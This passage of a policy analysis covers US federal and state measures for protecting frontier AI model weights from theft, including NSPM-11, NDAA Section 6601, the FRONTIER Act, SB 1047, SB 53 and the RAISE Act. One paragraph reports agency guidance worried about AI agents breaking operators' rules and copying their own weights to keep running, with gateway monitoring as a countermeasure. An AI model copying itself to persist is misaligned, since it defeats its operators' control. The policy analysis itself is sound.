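The two policies are harder to reconcile if the aim is to keep dangerous abilities from spreading. Under the plan, CAISI would work with developers to test frontier models for risks such as cyberattacks and chemical or biological weapons. But the plan gives nobody the power to delay a model's publication if the results are alarming. Withers thought the plan arguably left room for later restrictions, since an earlier federal report on open models had also declined to rule them out.

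President Trump did not add any such power when he signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. The section on frontier models in the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) states that it does not authorise requiring a licence or permit to publish or release a model. The companies are divided over the issue. The Wilson Center described Anthropic as an ardent opponent of open-source AI and reported that Nvidia and other American companies had formed an Open Secure AI Alliance in response.

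### How advocates reacted

Researchers at IAPS, which had asked for standards at SL4 and SL5, called the plan "a very promising start". Shaun Ee was pleased that the plan treated security as a foundation for innovation. He was concerned that China might steal or sabotage what the United States had paid for. Joe O'Brien welcomed the AI-ISAC, which resembled the "nervous system" for AI threats that IAPS had proposed.

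Advocates also proposed details where the White House had been vague. Christopher Covino wanted the clause on developers to lead to a full programme for sharing threat information, specialised teams to test companies' defences, and faster declassification of relevant intelligence. He asked for clear roles for CISA and the NSA, and suggested that a bill on NSA security planning could help. His reason was that unreleased models and research could benefit foreign adversaries.

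Bill Anderson-Samways set out three next steps for the government data centres:

- DARPA should fund new work on the security of AI hardware and its supply chain.
- The Defense Department should vet and monitor the private firms' staff who build the centres.
- Contractors should have to use these centres for training and adjusting military models as well as for running them.

The third step would extend protection back to training, when an attacker who tampers with a model could affect every later copy. It would also involve developers more directly, since they do most of the training.

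IAPS doubted whether agencies would have the budgets to carry out the security provisions. Jenny Marron pointed out that the three executive orders released with the plan covered only the parts meant to speed up AI. She expected agencies with fewer staff and less money to make trade-offs, and wondered whether security would get its own order. CAISI appears 17 times in the plan, but Ee and O'Brien noted that no law established it and that its survival had been uncertain until about six weeks earlier. Their colleague Cara Labrador thought federal law should give developers reasons to prioritise security and guard against model theft.

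Janet Egan of CNAS argued that rising training costs would give hostile states more reason to steal model weights. Companies lack the threat intelligence to judge this danger alone, so she thought federal help would fill a gap, provided it also reached data centre owners. She added that "mandatory requirements may ultimately be needed".

LawAI, a legal research group, praised the plan's "emphasis on physical and cybersecurity for frontier labs", a generous reading because the clause on developers does not mention physical security. LawAI cited Leopold Aschenbrenner's essays to support its concern about theft, so it added no new evidence of weak protection. CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, wrote that the administration's opposition to regulation could undermine efforts to make AI systems more secure.

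Many of the people who reacted this way had little reason to dismiss the plan, because they hoped to influence how agencies carried it out. Their lists of next steps are more informative than their praise, because they include almost everything needed to make the clause on developers work, which the plan leaves out.

### Work on the clause about developers

By 27 August 2026, the administration had completed a public output for seven of the 103 recommendations and partly carried out 54, according to the Wilson Center. Nine more were in progress, and outsiders could not verify the remaining 33. Agencies made the most progress on recommendations they could satisfy by issuing a document. When Kratsios summarised the plan for the House Science Committee in January, he gave removing barriers to innovation, securing energy and exporting American technology as the three priorities, and did not include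 lab security.

The White House partly answered Marron's question in its June 2026 executive order, more than ten months after she asked it. The order's opening section made it national policy to protect intellectual property from "exploitation and theft by adversaries", but none of the instructions that follow require an agency to help developers guard their models. The closest instruction covers models in the government's care. Developers may voluntarily give officials access to a powerful model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and the government must then protect it against hackers, insiders and disclosure. This precaution is sensible because each new group with access gives thieves another target.

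NSPM-11, the memorandum that offered security partnerships to willing companies, was issued three days later and is the clearest follow-up to the plan's clause on developers. The White House gave the NSA a part in this work but gave none to CAISI or DHS, which the plan had named. This partly answers Covino's question about roles, but CISA did not get the place he wanted for it.

The memorandum also singles out distillation attacks and does not mention model weights. This wording reflects the White House's accusation in April that China was distilling American models on an industrial scale (Government Executive, 2026). Partnerships could still cover weights, because the help on offer may include vetting staff and securing data centres. The memorandum does not require agencies to publish the agreements, so outsiders may never learn which companies joined or what help they received.

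### Work on secure data centres

NSPM-11 also gave officials until 3 September to write a roadmap for the government's AI computing, including new facilities with high security requirements. The memorandum only calls for a plan to commission these facilities, and the work depends on money from Congress, though the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) describes the memorandum as "driving the buildout" of them. The Wilson Center finished its audit a week before the roadmap was due, so it could record the instruction but not the result. Officials may keep much of the roadmap secret because it concerns intelligence agencies' computers.

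The standards have progressed further, with NIST publishing a first draft on the subject, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), on 27 July 2026, a year after the plan. The draft cites the plan's call for standards and compares AI data centres with scientific supercomputers, for which NIST already has security guidance. It divides an AI data centre into four zones, for computing, storage, outside access and management, and looks for threats that the existing guidance does not cover. For example, the access zone does much more in an AI data centre than in a scientific one, and the storage systems may share models with outside parties.

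In the draft, Guo and Tomlinson analysed threats and gave basic recommendations, which they expect to lay the groundwork for later guidelines. A law firm's alert, *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), overstated how far the draft goes by describing it as implementing the plan's recommendation. The draft covers only the computing environment and leaves the building, the site perimeter, power and cooling controls, suppliers and staff to a related project. The SL5 Task Force had started with several of those subjects.

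The White House wanted standards for military and intelligence data centres, but NIST's draft guidelines do not apply to national security systems unless the officials responsible for those systems approve. Private companies may use them voluntarily, so the guidelines could help a commercial developer before they bind any military or intelligence data centre. Guo and Tomlinson took comments until 25 September, so a final version was probably still some way off in early October.

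The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) has launched its first enterprise cloud for secret data. The Wilson Center found that NNSA had published no figures on how much agencies use the cloud or how well it performs. In June 2026, a second memorandum, NSPM-12, addressed cloud security for national security systems. Both may make advanced models more secure when the government uses them, but neither covers the servers where developers train new models.

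### Work on information sharing and secure design

It is unclear how far DHS has got with the AI-ISAC, which does not appear in the Wilson Center's account of the plan's first year. In the June executive order, the White House told the Treasury, the NSA and CISA to form a similar-sounding body, an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse, within 30 days, in voluntary collaboration with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure. The clearinghouse would find and check software weaknesses and coordinate repairs. AI developers could benefit from the repairs because they also run a lot of software, but a list of software flaws would not help them detect spies among their job applicants.

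NIST has been working on secure design through its *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* (the Cyber AI Profile), a set of guidelines for both protecting AI systems and using AI for defence. The agency discussed a preliminary draft at a workshop in January 2026, along with instructions for applying its SP 800-53 catalogue to AI, according to NIST's *Comment & Save the Date Now!*. RAND's SL3 controls come from the same catalogue, so a company could combine them with NIST's guidance fairly easily.

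The plan had assigned the intelligence agencies to publish an assurance standard for AI. NSPM-11 then required defence and intelligence officials to agree within 120 days on baseline AI security practices for the national security agencies, which suggests that the agencies did not yet have a common set. In October 2026, NIST, the NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for responding to incidents in which AI agents break their operators' rules, and NIST presented them as progress on the plan, as ExecutiveGov reported.

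### Documents and changes in protection

A government document can improve a developer's security only if the developer acts on it, and no public evidence shows that any developer has changed its security because of the plan. Guo and Tomlinson's draft, for example, covers threats to baseboard management controllers, small computers inside servers that let administrators control the machines remotely. A developer that read the draft could move these controllers to a network that few employees can reach, giving a thief one fewer route to the model weights.

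The House Science Committee (2026) listed CAISI's assigned tasks, which included evaluating American and foreign models and serving as industry's main contact for AI testing. By August 2026, CAISI had published evaluations of several Chinese models, which were some of the plan's most visible results. These evaluations help officials judge what a competitor's model can do, but they don't measure how easily that competitor could steal an American model.

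Developers may have improved their security since July 2025 for reasons unrelated to federal help, such as customer pressure or undisclosed breaches. Agencies could isolate the effect of that help by testing each partner's defences before it begins and again some months later. NSPM-11 already allows joint exercises in attacking AI systems, and the agencies could publish how many serious weaknesses the exercises found and how many the companies fixed, without naming anyone. The Wilson Center proposed that Congress require regular public reports on all 103 recommendations. Those reports would be more useful if they included these figures rather than another count of documents.

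## Lab security bills in Congress

A law can require an agency to produce a specific document by a set date, whereas an agency can follow a White House plan by holding a few meetings. In June 2025, a month before the AI Action Plan, four House members introduced a bill with such a requirement for lab security. A weaker version became law that December as part of the annual National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA).

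### The Advanced AI Security Readiness Act

Representative Darin LaHood, a Republican, introduced the *Advanced AI Security Readiness Act* on 11 June 2025. Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, joined him, as did John Moolenaar and Raja Krishnamoorthi, then the chairman and senior Democrat of the House select committee on China. The bill would have required the NSA's AI Security Center to write an "AI Security Playbook" for protecting the most dangerous AI systems from theft by states and other well-funded attackers.

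The sponsors defined these terms broadly. The playbook would cover any advanced AI, private or public, if the NSA's director decided that its theft would gravely threaten national security. Their examples included systems that match human experts at hacking or persuasion. Theft meant taking models, weights, architectures or "core algorithmic insights" through hacking, insiders, side channels such as stray radio signals, or exploiting public interfaces. The last method probably includes distillation.

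In the playbook, the NSA would have had to:

- find weaknesses in advanced AI data centres and at developers, especially those that ordinary computer systems do not share
- identify the models, insights and other information that would most help a thief catch up
- set out ways to detect, prevent and respond to attacks
- identify the levels of security, "if any", that would need substantial government involvement in developing or overseeing highly advanced AI
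- explain what that involvement would look like, and describe a hypothetical project to build such AI in a highly secure government environment

The hypothetical project had to include protection for model weights, staff vetting and security clearances, counterintelligence, and emergency plans. Leopold Aschenbrenner and Gladstone AI had already argued that the government might need to run or closely supervise such a project. The NSA could have tested their argument against intelligence unavailable to outsiders.

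The sponsors added that the request to identify those security levels would not authorise regulation. A developer could still reasonably worry about the answer, because if the NSA found that no company could protect the most powerful models alone, officials who wanted to take over their development would have a much stronger case.

The NSA would also have had to interview experts, review companies' safety policies, hold roundtables, visit AI development sites and work with a federally funded research centre that had studied how to protect models from states. That description fits RAND, though the bill does not name it. The intelligence committees would have received a progress report after 90 days and a final report after 270, with one version for companies and another for the public.

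Americans for Responsible Innovation endorsed the bill. The group's president, Brad Carson, called it "the first step toward hardening lab security" (quoted by MacKenzie). This was fair, because the bill placed requirements only on the NSA. Developers could have ignored the playbook, which puts it at step 2 of the scale of commitment.

In November 2025, Senators Todd Young and Mark Kelly, a Republican and a Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, introduced a companion bill. Kelly wanted the NSA "prepared to spot attacks early", according to his office's *Kelly, Young Introduce Legislation to Protect American AI Innovation*. The bill kept the interviews and facility visits but gave the NSA more time, with a first report due after 180 days and a second a year later, ExecutiveGov reported. It also called for the agency to consult the national laboratories and the Commerce, Defense and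 Homeland Security departments.

### What Section 6601 kept

One of the eight divisions of the 2026 defense act is the year's intelligence authorisation act (U.S. Congress' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025)). The House and Senate intelligence committees negotiated that division between themselves, according to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Joint Explanatory Statement to Accompany the Intelligence Authorization Act*. The division includes U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601* (2025), which became law on 18 December 2025. The table compares Section 6601 with the House bill.

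| Subject | House bill, June 2025 | Section 6601 |
|---|---|---|
| Product | A playbook of strategies | Security guidance |
| Attackers | States and other well-funded attackers | "Nation-state adversaries" only |
| Danger | Theft, defined in detail | Theft and sabotage, with no new definitions |
| Weaknesses to find | In data centres and at developers | In advanced AI technologies |
| What would help an adversary | Models, key components and core insights | Parts of the supply chain, development process or product life cycle |
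| Defence | Detect, prevent and respond | Identify, protect, detect, respond and recover |
| When government would have to be involved | NSA must identify the security levels | Absent |
| Hypothetical secure government project | NSA must describe it | Absent |
| Work with developers and researchers | Required, including site visits | Optional |
| Reports to Congress | After 90 and 270 days | None |
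| Publication | One version for companies, one for the public | NSA must publish, but chooses the recipients and may classify the guidance |

Section 6601 keeps the House bill's main request and expands it in some respects. It requires the NSA to consider sabotage and the whole supply chain, which the House bill covered less directly. It does not mention model weights or algorithmic insights, but its wording is broad enough for the NSA to write about both. Some of the new wording resembles the Senate version, which also called for "guidance" and used the same five verbs for defence, but the resemblance does not show who made the cuts or why.

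Section 6601 sets no deadline for the NSA. If the House bill had become law on the same day as Section 6601, Congress would have received a progress report by 18 March 2026 and the final report by 14 September. Members of the intelligence committees can still ask about progress, but they have to do so on their own initiative.

Making collaboration optional may do less harm, because the NSA would struggle to write useful guidance without talking to developers. But it could talk only to one or two friendly companies and never examine those with the weakest security. Section 6601 also lets the agency provide computing resources to its partners, an incentive the House bill lacked.

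The analysis of government involvement will be harder to replace. Another section of the defense act creates a committee of senior defense officials to plan for artificial general intelligence, as the Lawfare article *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling* explains (Kraus, 2026). That committee could consider when private security is no longer enough, but it may never do so because its main duties are forecasting, threat analysis and military planning.

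### Whether the NSA has published the guidance

As of mid-November 2026, eleven months after Section 6601 became law, the NSA appears not to have published guidance on protecting developers from theft. The law allows classified guidance, so the agency may have given some to selected companies.

The web page of the unit responsible for the guidance, NSA's *Super Intelligence Security Center*, mentions theft among the dangers to AI systems. It says the centre aims to promote secure AI within national security systems and the defence industry. That industry includes frontier developers that supply the military, but protecting their unreleased models is a small part of the centre's broad mission.

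The NSA has meanwhile helped to publish guidance on related subjects:

- In March 2026 it described weaknesses in AI supply chains, from training data to hardware and outside services, according to CADE's *NSA issues guidance on AI supply chain risks and cybersecurity vulnerabilities*. This is close to one of the elements in Section 6601.
- In April it joined Australia's cybersecurity agency and others in advising organisations on how to adopt AI agents (NSA, 2026).
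- In May it covered the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting AI models to other software, as Jamison (2026) reported in *NSA Urges Stronger Security Measures for Model Context Protocol Deployments*.
- In October it published practices with NIST and CISA for handling agents that break their operators' rules.

The October practices come closest to preventing theft of weights. According to the National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the agencies worry about an agent copying its own weights to keep itself running. The agencies recommend giving agents as little access as possible and sending network traffic through a monitored gateway that allows only approved connections. These measures would also obstruct a human thief working from the same machines. But the practices concern training and testing, and do not cover spies among the staff or physical attacks on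 a data centre.

### Security conditions in defense contracts

Section 1513 of the same defense act is more binding. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) describes it as an order to develop physical security and cybersecurity requirements for buying certain AI systems. According to Kraus, all the relevant contracts will require companies to meet the resulting standards. This is step 4 of the scale and resembles the contract conditions that Anthropic and ARI requested in 2025.

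The section applies to companies that supply AI to the Defense Department. These already include frontier developers such as Google and xAI, whose tools were on the department's GenAI.mil platform when it launched in December 2025. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has said the world's leading models will soon be on all the department's networks. If so, most American frontier developers might have to accept the conditions or lose a large customer.

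Section 1513 does not affect developers with no defence business. Its effect on other developers depends on how officials write the contracts, because Congress wanted the standards to reduce the department's risks from using AI. Officials could read this narrowly and require protection only for the servers that run a model for the military. They could also require developers to protect every copy of the weights, on the grounds that an enemy could study any stolen copy for weaknesses. Even this broader reading might exclude an unreleased model that the military does not use.

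The department will also have to decide how to check compliance. Its earlier reliance on contractors' self-assessments worked badly. A standard at RAND's SL3 with outside testing could greatly improve security, much more than a form that companies fill in themselves would.

Kraus doubts that the department will carry out all of the act's safety provisions in the spirit of the text, because its own AI strategy treats delay as a greater danger than imperfect AI. He is more optimistic about cybersecurity, where Congress and the department seem to agree.

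### What the 2027 bills would add

Senator Tom Cotton's committee reported the *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) to the full Senate in May 2026. Four of the bill's sections relate to lab security.

Section 701 would start a three-year pilot in which the NSA shares intelligence with AI companies. The NSA could warn them about break-ins, sabotage, and attempts to copy a model's abilities. Anthropic and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy had both asked for classified warnings. The pilot would include only companies that serve the military or intelligence agencies. The NSA could also choose among them partly by how mature their cybersecurity is, which might exclude the developers that most need help. The section would bar the pilot from setting standards or recommending best practices.

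Section 704 would have the NSA open a secure test-bed where researchers could examine unreleased models, if the developers agreed. The NSA would then share guidance on fixing any security problems. The section needs redrafting because it relies on resources from Biden's revoked Executive Order 14110 and renumbers the underlying law without accounting for Section 6601's changes.

Section 709 would require intelligence officials to assess the risks of exporting AI technology, including any American model weights, at least 90 days before the Commerce Department licensed the export. With the AI diffusion rule gone, the assessments would probably mostly cover chips and chipmaking equipment.

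Section 710 concerns the process agencies use to decide whether to reveal a software flaw or keep it secret for their own spying. The NSA would report on whether this process can handle flaws in AI systems, including ones that let someone steal a model. Telling a developer about such a flaw would help the developer, but the agency might lose a way into a foreign system with the same weakness.

None of the four sections would set a deadline for the guidance the NSA is already required to produce, restore the analysis of government involvement, or require developers to improve their security.

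Chips have dominated the debate over the 2027 defense act. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by 1 December 2026, lawmakers were trying to add language from four bills on chip exports. Interest had grown after reports that foreign intelligence had targeted Nvidia's chief executive. Those reports concerned an attempt to gain influence through a personal relationship. RAND's experts ranked that kind of danger first among threats to algorithmic insights, but the proposed remedy was tighter export controls.

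### Why Congress uses the defense bill

Kraus points out that most successful federal AI legislation since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 has passed as part of the annual defense bill. Congress has passed one every year for more than six decades, and few members want to vote against the military's budget because of one section on AI. Supporters of a small measure can therefore focus on persuading the bill's negotiators instead of finding time for a separate debate and vote in each chamber.

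Congress can also return to the subject each year, so a group whose provision is dropped in December can ask for it again a few months later. The 2025 act gave the NSA's AI Security Center a basis in law, and the 2026 act directed it to write guidance on theft. The Senate's 2027 bill would add the test-bed and the intelligence pilot.

The disadvantage is that the negotiators can drop any part that causes trouble, and they have good reason to drop a controversial study from a bill with hundreds of other sections. Outsiders may not notice. Kraus notes that the 2026 act runs to 1,259 pages and that its AI provisions may get less news coverage as a result. The negotiators also left out a renewal of the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which gives companies legal protection when they share threat information with the government. The Congressional Research Service reported that the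 2015 act expired in January 2026. Congress revived it in February, but only until the end of September, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

The committees in charge also influence what the bills contain. The armed services and intelligence committees oversee the Pentagon and the spy agencies, so they can most easily assign work to those agencies or set conditions for their suppliers. House leaders sent the main bills that would directly regulate AI developers to the Energy and Commerce Committee. But the 2026 defense act also restricts private American investment in Chinese AI, so Congress can regulate companies through the defense bill if its leaders agree strongly enough.

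### Bills to report stolen weights

Earlier proposals for incident reporting were mostly less strict. *Message Incoming* (Croxton, Robusto and colleagues, June 2024) suggested that Congress create a voluntary national hub where AI developers and whistleblowers could report security breaches and other dangers. A stricter bill from 2025 would have had the Energy Department oversee models trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Other members of Congress have proposed measures to counter distillation and to have the government review models before release.

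Cybersecurity Dive also reported on a House AI bill that would have the Government Accountability Office audit the measures protecting model weights. The audit would be a study, which is only step 1 of the scale, but it could produce the first independent account of how well developers protect their weights. The auditors would need the right to enter the companies and test their defences, because in interviews alone they would hear only what the companies already say.

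Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Incident Reporting Act on 25 June 2026. The bill's text (U.S. Congress, *AI Incident Reporting Act*, 2026) would require certain developers to send reports to the Secretary of Commerce. The Commerce Department would choose which models are covered after consulting developers and other experts. According to Moran's press release, published by Capitol Releases, developers would have to report incidents such as theft of model weights, or unauthorised access to them, within seven days of discovery. The department would then have 48 hours to tell congressional leaders about the most serious incidents. Moran's examples of the most serious incidents include a model that can improve itself, but do not include the theft of model weights.

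This disclosure duty, at step 3, would require the five companies to provide some of the information Ro Khanna requested from them. Khanna also wanted to know about failed attempts, which a developer might not have to report.

### The FRONTIER Act

A more ambitious bill followed on 23 July. Three Republicans and three Democrats, led by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, sponsored it, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Representative Obernolte's office. The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026) sorts developers into tiers by computing power and money, and each tier also has the duties of the tier above it in the table.

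| Developer | Who qualifies | Duties that concern weights |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Anyone that has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Report to Commerce within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that someone has accessed, altered or taken the weights |
| Large frontier | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | Publish and follow a safety framework that covers the security of unpublished weights, and hire an outside auditor every year |
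| Very large frontier | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years | Let a licensed verifier judge, at least every six months, whether its framework and practices are adequate |

The bill's strength depends on the minimum requirements for the frameworks, which a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would set. If the Under Secretary required defences equal to SL3, the law would reach step 6, because auditors would check compliance with a legal minimum. If the rules only required each company to explain its own approach, the bill would be closer to step 3, and auditors would confirm only that a company does what it has promised, even if that is little. The verifiers for the largest companies could still object to a weak framework.

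The reporting duty would cover much more than confirmed theft. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a LessWrong post about the bill, notes that most reportable events do not require any harm, and that unauthorised access to weights is enough. Each year from 2028, the Under Secretary would give Congress anonymous totals of these incidents. Outsiders could then estimate how many known thefts stay secret, though not how many go unnoticed. A 72-hour reporting deadline would not have helped Google discover Linwei Ding's copying sooner, because the 72 hours start only when the company has evidence.

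Several known incidents would probably not have been reportable as attacks on weights. The hacker who breached OpenAI in 2023 and Ding both took designs, and the group that reportedly gained access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview used the model without copying it. The flaws William Saunders described would not count either unless someone had exploited them. Adding algorithmic insights to the list would close part of this gap, but companies would need a clear definition, since researchers constantly exchange minor ideas.

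The Under Secretary could raise the bill's thresholds but not lower them. This suits legislators worried about burdening small companies, but Congress would have to amend the law to lower the computing threshold once training methods became efficient enough to make it outdated.

A developer that broke the reporting or framework rules would risk a fine of up to $1 million a day, a fifth of the daily amount in RAND's example. A court could also order the company to comply. A developer could redact parts of its published framework to protect its security if it gave the Under Secretary the full text. This seems a sensible compromise, but the Under Secretary's files would become a good target for a thief who wanted to learn how several companies guard their weights.

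### After the November 2026 elections

Neither bill had left committee before the elections. LegiScan's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) lists Moran as the only sponsor and Energy and Commerce as the committee. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that Obernolte and Trahan's bill went to the same committee and to the Science Committee. Both bills will expire when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless it passes them first, so their sponsors will probably have to reintroduce them.

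Democrats won both chambers, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. According to Lau and colleagues, Trahan, a Democrat, is rewriting the FRONTIER Act and may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not agreed to her changes. Her version would expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit rules for AI systems that help build their successors. SL5's designers had that kind of development in mind, so the rules could draw more attention to the models that most need protection, but they would not necessarily improve the security of the weights.

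Moran will be in the minority, but he is one of three leaders of the new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. The caucus has more than two dozen members from both parties and plans to help write AI bills. Mandatory incident reporting also has support outside Congress, including from Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders.

The new majority will still need Republican votes, because Democrats are four seats short of the 60 votes that usually end debate in the Senate. If President Trump vetoed a bill, overriding him would take two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member voted. Sponsors who cannot find those votes may try to attach a shorter version to the 2028 defense bill, but they would again have to negotiate over what to leave out.

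## State laws on developer security

California, New York and Illinois have moved faster than Congress, passing laws that require large frontier developers to publish how they protect model weights. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to protect the weights, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024.

### SB 1047 and the duty to protect models

State senator Scott Wiener wrote SB 1047 to cover models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million, along with expensive modified versions of them. The final text, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), required developers to have "reasonable administrative, technical, and physical cybersecurity protections" in place before training a covered model. The protections had to suit the model's risks, including the risk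 from "advanced persistent threats", which are skilled, well-funded attackers, such as state hacking groups, who try to gain lasting access to a network.

The bill would have required developers to tell the state's attorney general about stolen weights within 72 hours if the theft demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm, such as mass casualties. From 2026, developers would also have had to hire an outside auditor every year and show the auditor their unredacted documents. A legal duty with an outside check belongs at step 6 of the scale of commitment, but the veto kept the bill from taking effect.

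The bill did not say how much protection was reasonable. A court would have considered, among other things, how a company's safety protocol compared with those of developers with similar models. If the whole industry had weak security, a company could have used that in its defence. An official who wanted SL3 would have had to get it into the audit regulations or persuade a judge that reasonable protection meant SL3.

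A first violation could have brought a fine of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and later violations up to 30%. For a $200 million training run, the maximum fines would have been $20 million and $60 million. They would have applied only if the violation caused harm or theft of property, or created an imminent threat to public safety. The attorney general could also have asked a court to order a company to comply, and an order before a theft might have been more useful than a fine afterward.

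### Objections from open-model developers and start-ups

The security duty in SB 1047 would have been difficult for developers of open models to meet. They would have had to prevent "unsafe post-training modifications", but anyone who downloads a model's weights can modify them. The bill would also have required developers to be able to shut their models down, which is impossible once copies are on other people's computers.

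The final text partly addressed this problem by limiting both duties to copies that the developer controls. A company that published its weights would not have had to shut down other people's copies, but it would still have had to test beforehand whether their modifications could make the model dangerous. It would also have been barred from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The AI Alliance Association, an industry group, later made a similar objection to New York's bill. It argued that developers cannot foresee every harmful use of their products and that the bill would curb open-source development, according to IAPP's *NY sends AI frontier model bill to the governor's desk*. This is a good argument against holding developers responsible for everything strangers do, but a weaker one against requiring them to test for a few catastrophic uses.

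The cost thresholds would have exempted most start-ups from direct duties. A company that spent less than $10 million adapting someone else's model would not have counted as a developer. It could still have suffered if a larger company had stopped publishing models because of the bill.

The clause on state hackers also drew criticism. A forum post, *A Major Flaw in SP1047 re APTs and Sophisticated Threat Actors*, called it the bill's biggest flaw, but quoted a draft without the word "reasonable". RAND doubted in 2024 that any company could stop a top-priority operation by a leading state. Unlike a duty to take reasonable precautions, an absolute duty to stop such operations would therefore have put every developer in breach.

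Anthropic wanted changes too. Zvi wrote in *Guide to SB 1047* that the company had sent a "Support if Amended" letter and was behind many of the last amendments. He thought some of these compromises slightly weakened the bill's protections to meet objections.

### SB 53 and the duty to publish

Wiener tried again in 2025 with SB 53, which became law on 29 September and took effect on 1 January 2026. A California Legislature analysis lists its sponsors as Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* linked the new approach to a report by the governor's AI experts, which had strongly emphasised transparency. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) described SB 1047 as a stricter version of SB 53.

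The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) places its main duties on developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and have over $500 million in annual revenue. Each must publish a framework describing its approach to ten subjects, including "cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights" against unauthorized changes or transfers by insiders or outsiders.

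SB 53 is at step 3 because a company that let 500 engineers copy its newest model would meet the security clause as long as it disclosed this in its framework. Under SB 1047, the attorney general could have argued that the company's protection of the model was unreasonable.

The law is a fairly strong version of step 3 because it also requires a developer to follow its own framework. If a company promises that two people will approve every transfer of weights and then lets engineers skip this approval, the attorney general can sue. Promises like those developers made at the White House in 2023 become enforceable once a company puts them in its framework. But the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, less than 0.2% of a covered company's annual revenue, and a company can reduce its legal risk by promising less.

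Another gap is that SB 53 does not define "unreleased." The word could cover all weights that the developer has not published, including those of most commercial models. It could also cover only the weights of models that are not yet on the market, in which case a company could stop describing how it protects a model's weights once customers started using the model.

SB 53's reporting rule is weaker than SB 1047's. Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", but the theft of model weights counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a foreign intelligence agency copied a company's best model and no one was hurt, the company would not have to report the theft to the state. From 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymized information about reported incidents each year, but it would probably leave out such a theft.

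### Whistleblowers under SB 53

SB 53 may help the state learn about weak security that companies do not disclose. The law protects "covered employees", who are responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents. Developers may not punish them for reporting certain dangers to the attorney general, federal authorities or managers who can investigate, or make them sign agreements that prevent such reports. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

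An engineer who guards model weights would probably count as a covered employee under SB 53. If the company was ignoring its published security practices, the engineer could safely report the violation. Reporting a weakness that didn't violate those practices would be harder, because the engineer would need reasonable cause to believe that it created a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

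Someone like William Saunders, who worked on understanding models, might not be covered, though California's general whistleblower law would still apply. SB 1047 would have protected employees whatever their job, and many contractors. The federal whistleblower bill would more directly protect people who report security vulnerabilities.

### What an outsider can learn from a framework

Google DeepMind's safety policy, the kind of document SB 53 now requires, shows how disclosure can help. Sella Nevo could criticise its SL2 target only because the company had published it. Customers or legislators can also compare the target with those of other developers and press for a higher level.

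A security target in a framework does not show readers whether the company has met it. Readers would also want to know how many people can copy the model weights, what happened when testers last tried to steal them, and whether a contractor has a forgotten copy. SB 53 does not require companies to include any of this information in their frameworks, or even to name a security level.

SB 53 also lets a developer redact what it needs to in order to protect its cybersecurity or trade secrets. The developer has to describe what it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the unredacted version for five years. SB 1047 would have let the attorney general see the full protocol on request, but SB 53 has no such provision.

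SB 1047 also required developers to write their protocols precisely enough for an outsider to check compliance. SB 53 dropped this requirement, so a company could write that it uses "industry-standard protections", and nobody could easily show that it had violated its protocol.

### New York's retreat from a security standard

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. The original version, published by the New York State Senate, required large developers to describe "reasonable" cybersecurity protections that would appropriately reduce risk. Theft of model weights counted as a safety incident if it gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*.

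Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) presented the New York bill as the better model because it required companies to have reasonable cybersecurity protections. On that reading, the original bill belonged at step 5. The group also wanted federal agencies to be able to set and enforce standards, and worried that SB 53 would become outdated because California's officials can only recommend changes.

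New York's governor signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 after negotiating changes with lawmakers, and signed those changes on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment repealed and replaced the original article. Its clause on weights uses California's wording, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* shows, so the RAISE Act moves down to step 3. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

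New York kept a 72-hour deadline for incident reports, compared with California's 15 days. The final act dropped the outside audits and whistleblower protections that were in earlier drafts, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. It includes a section on rulemaking authority, which might let officials ask for more detail about security than California gets.

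### Illinois's audits

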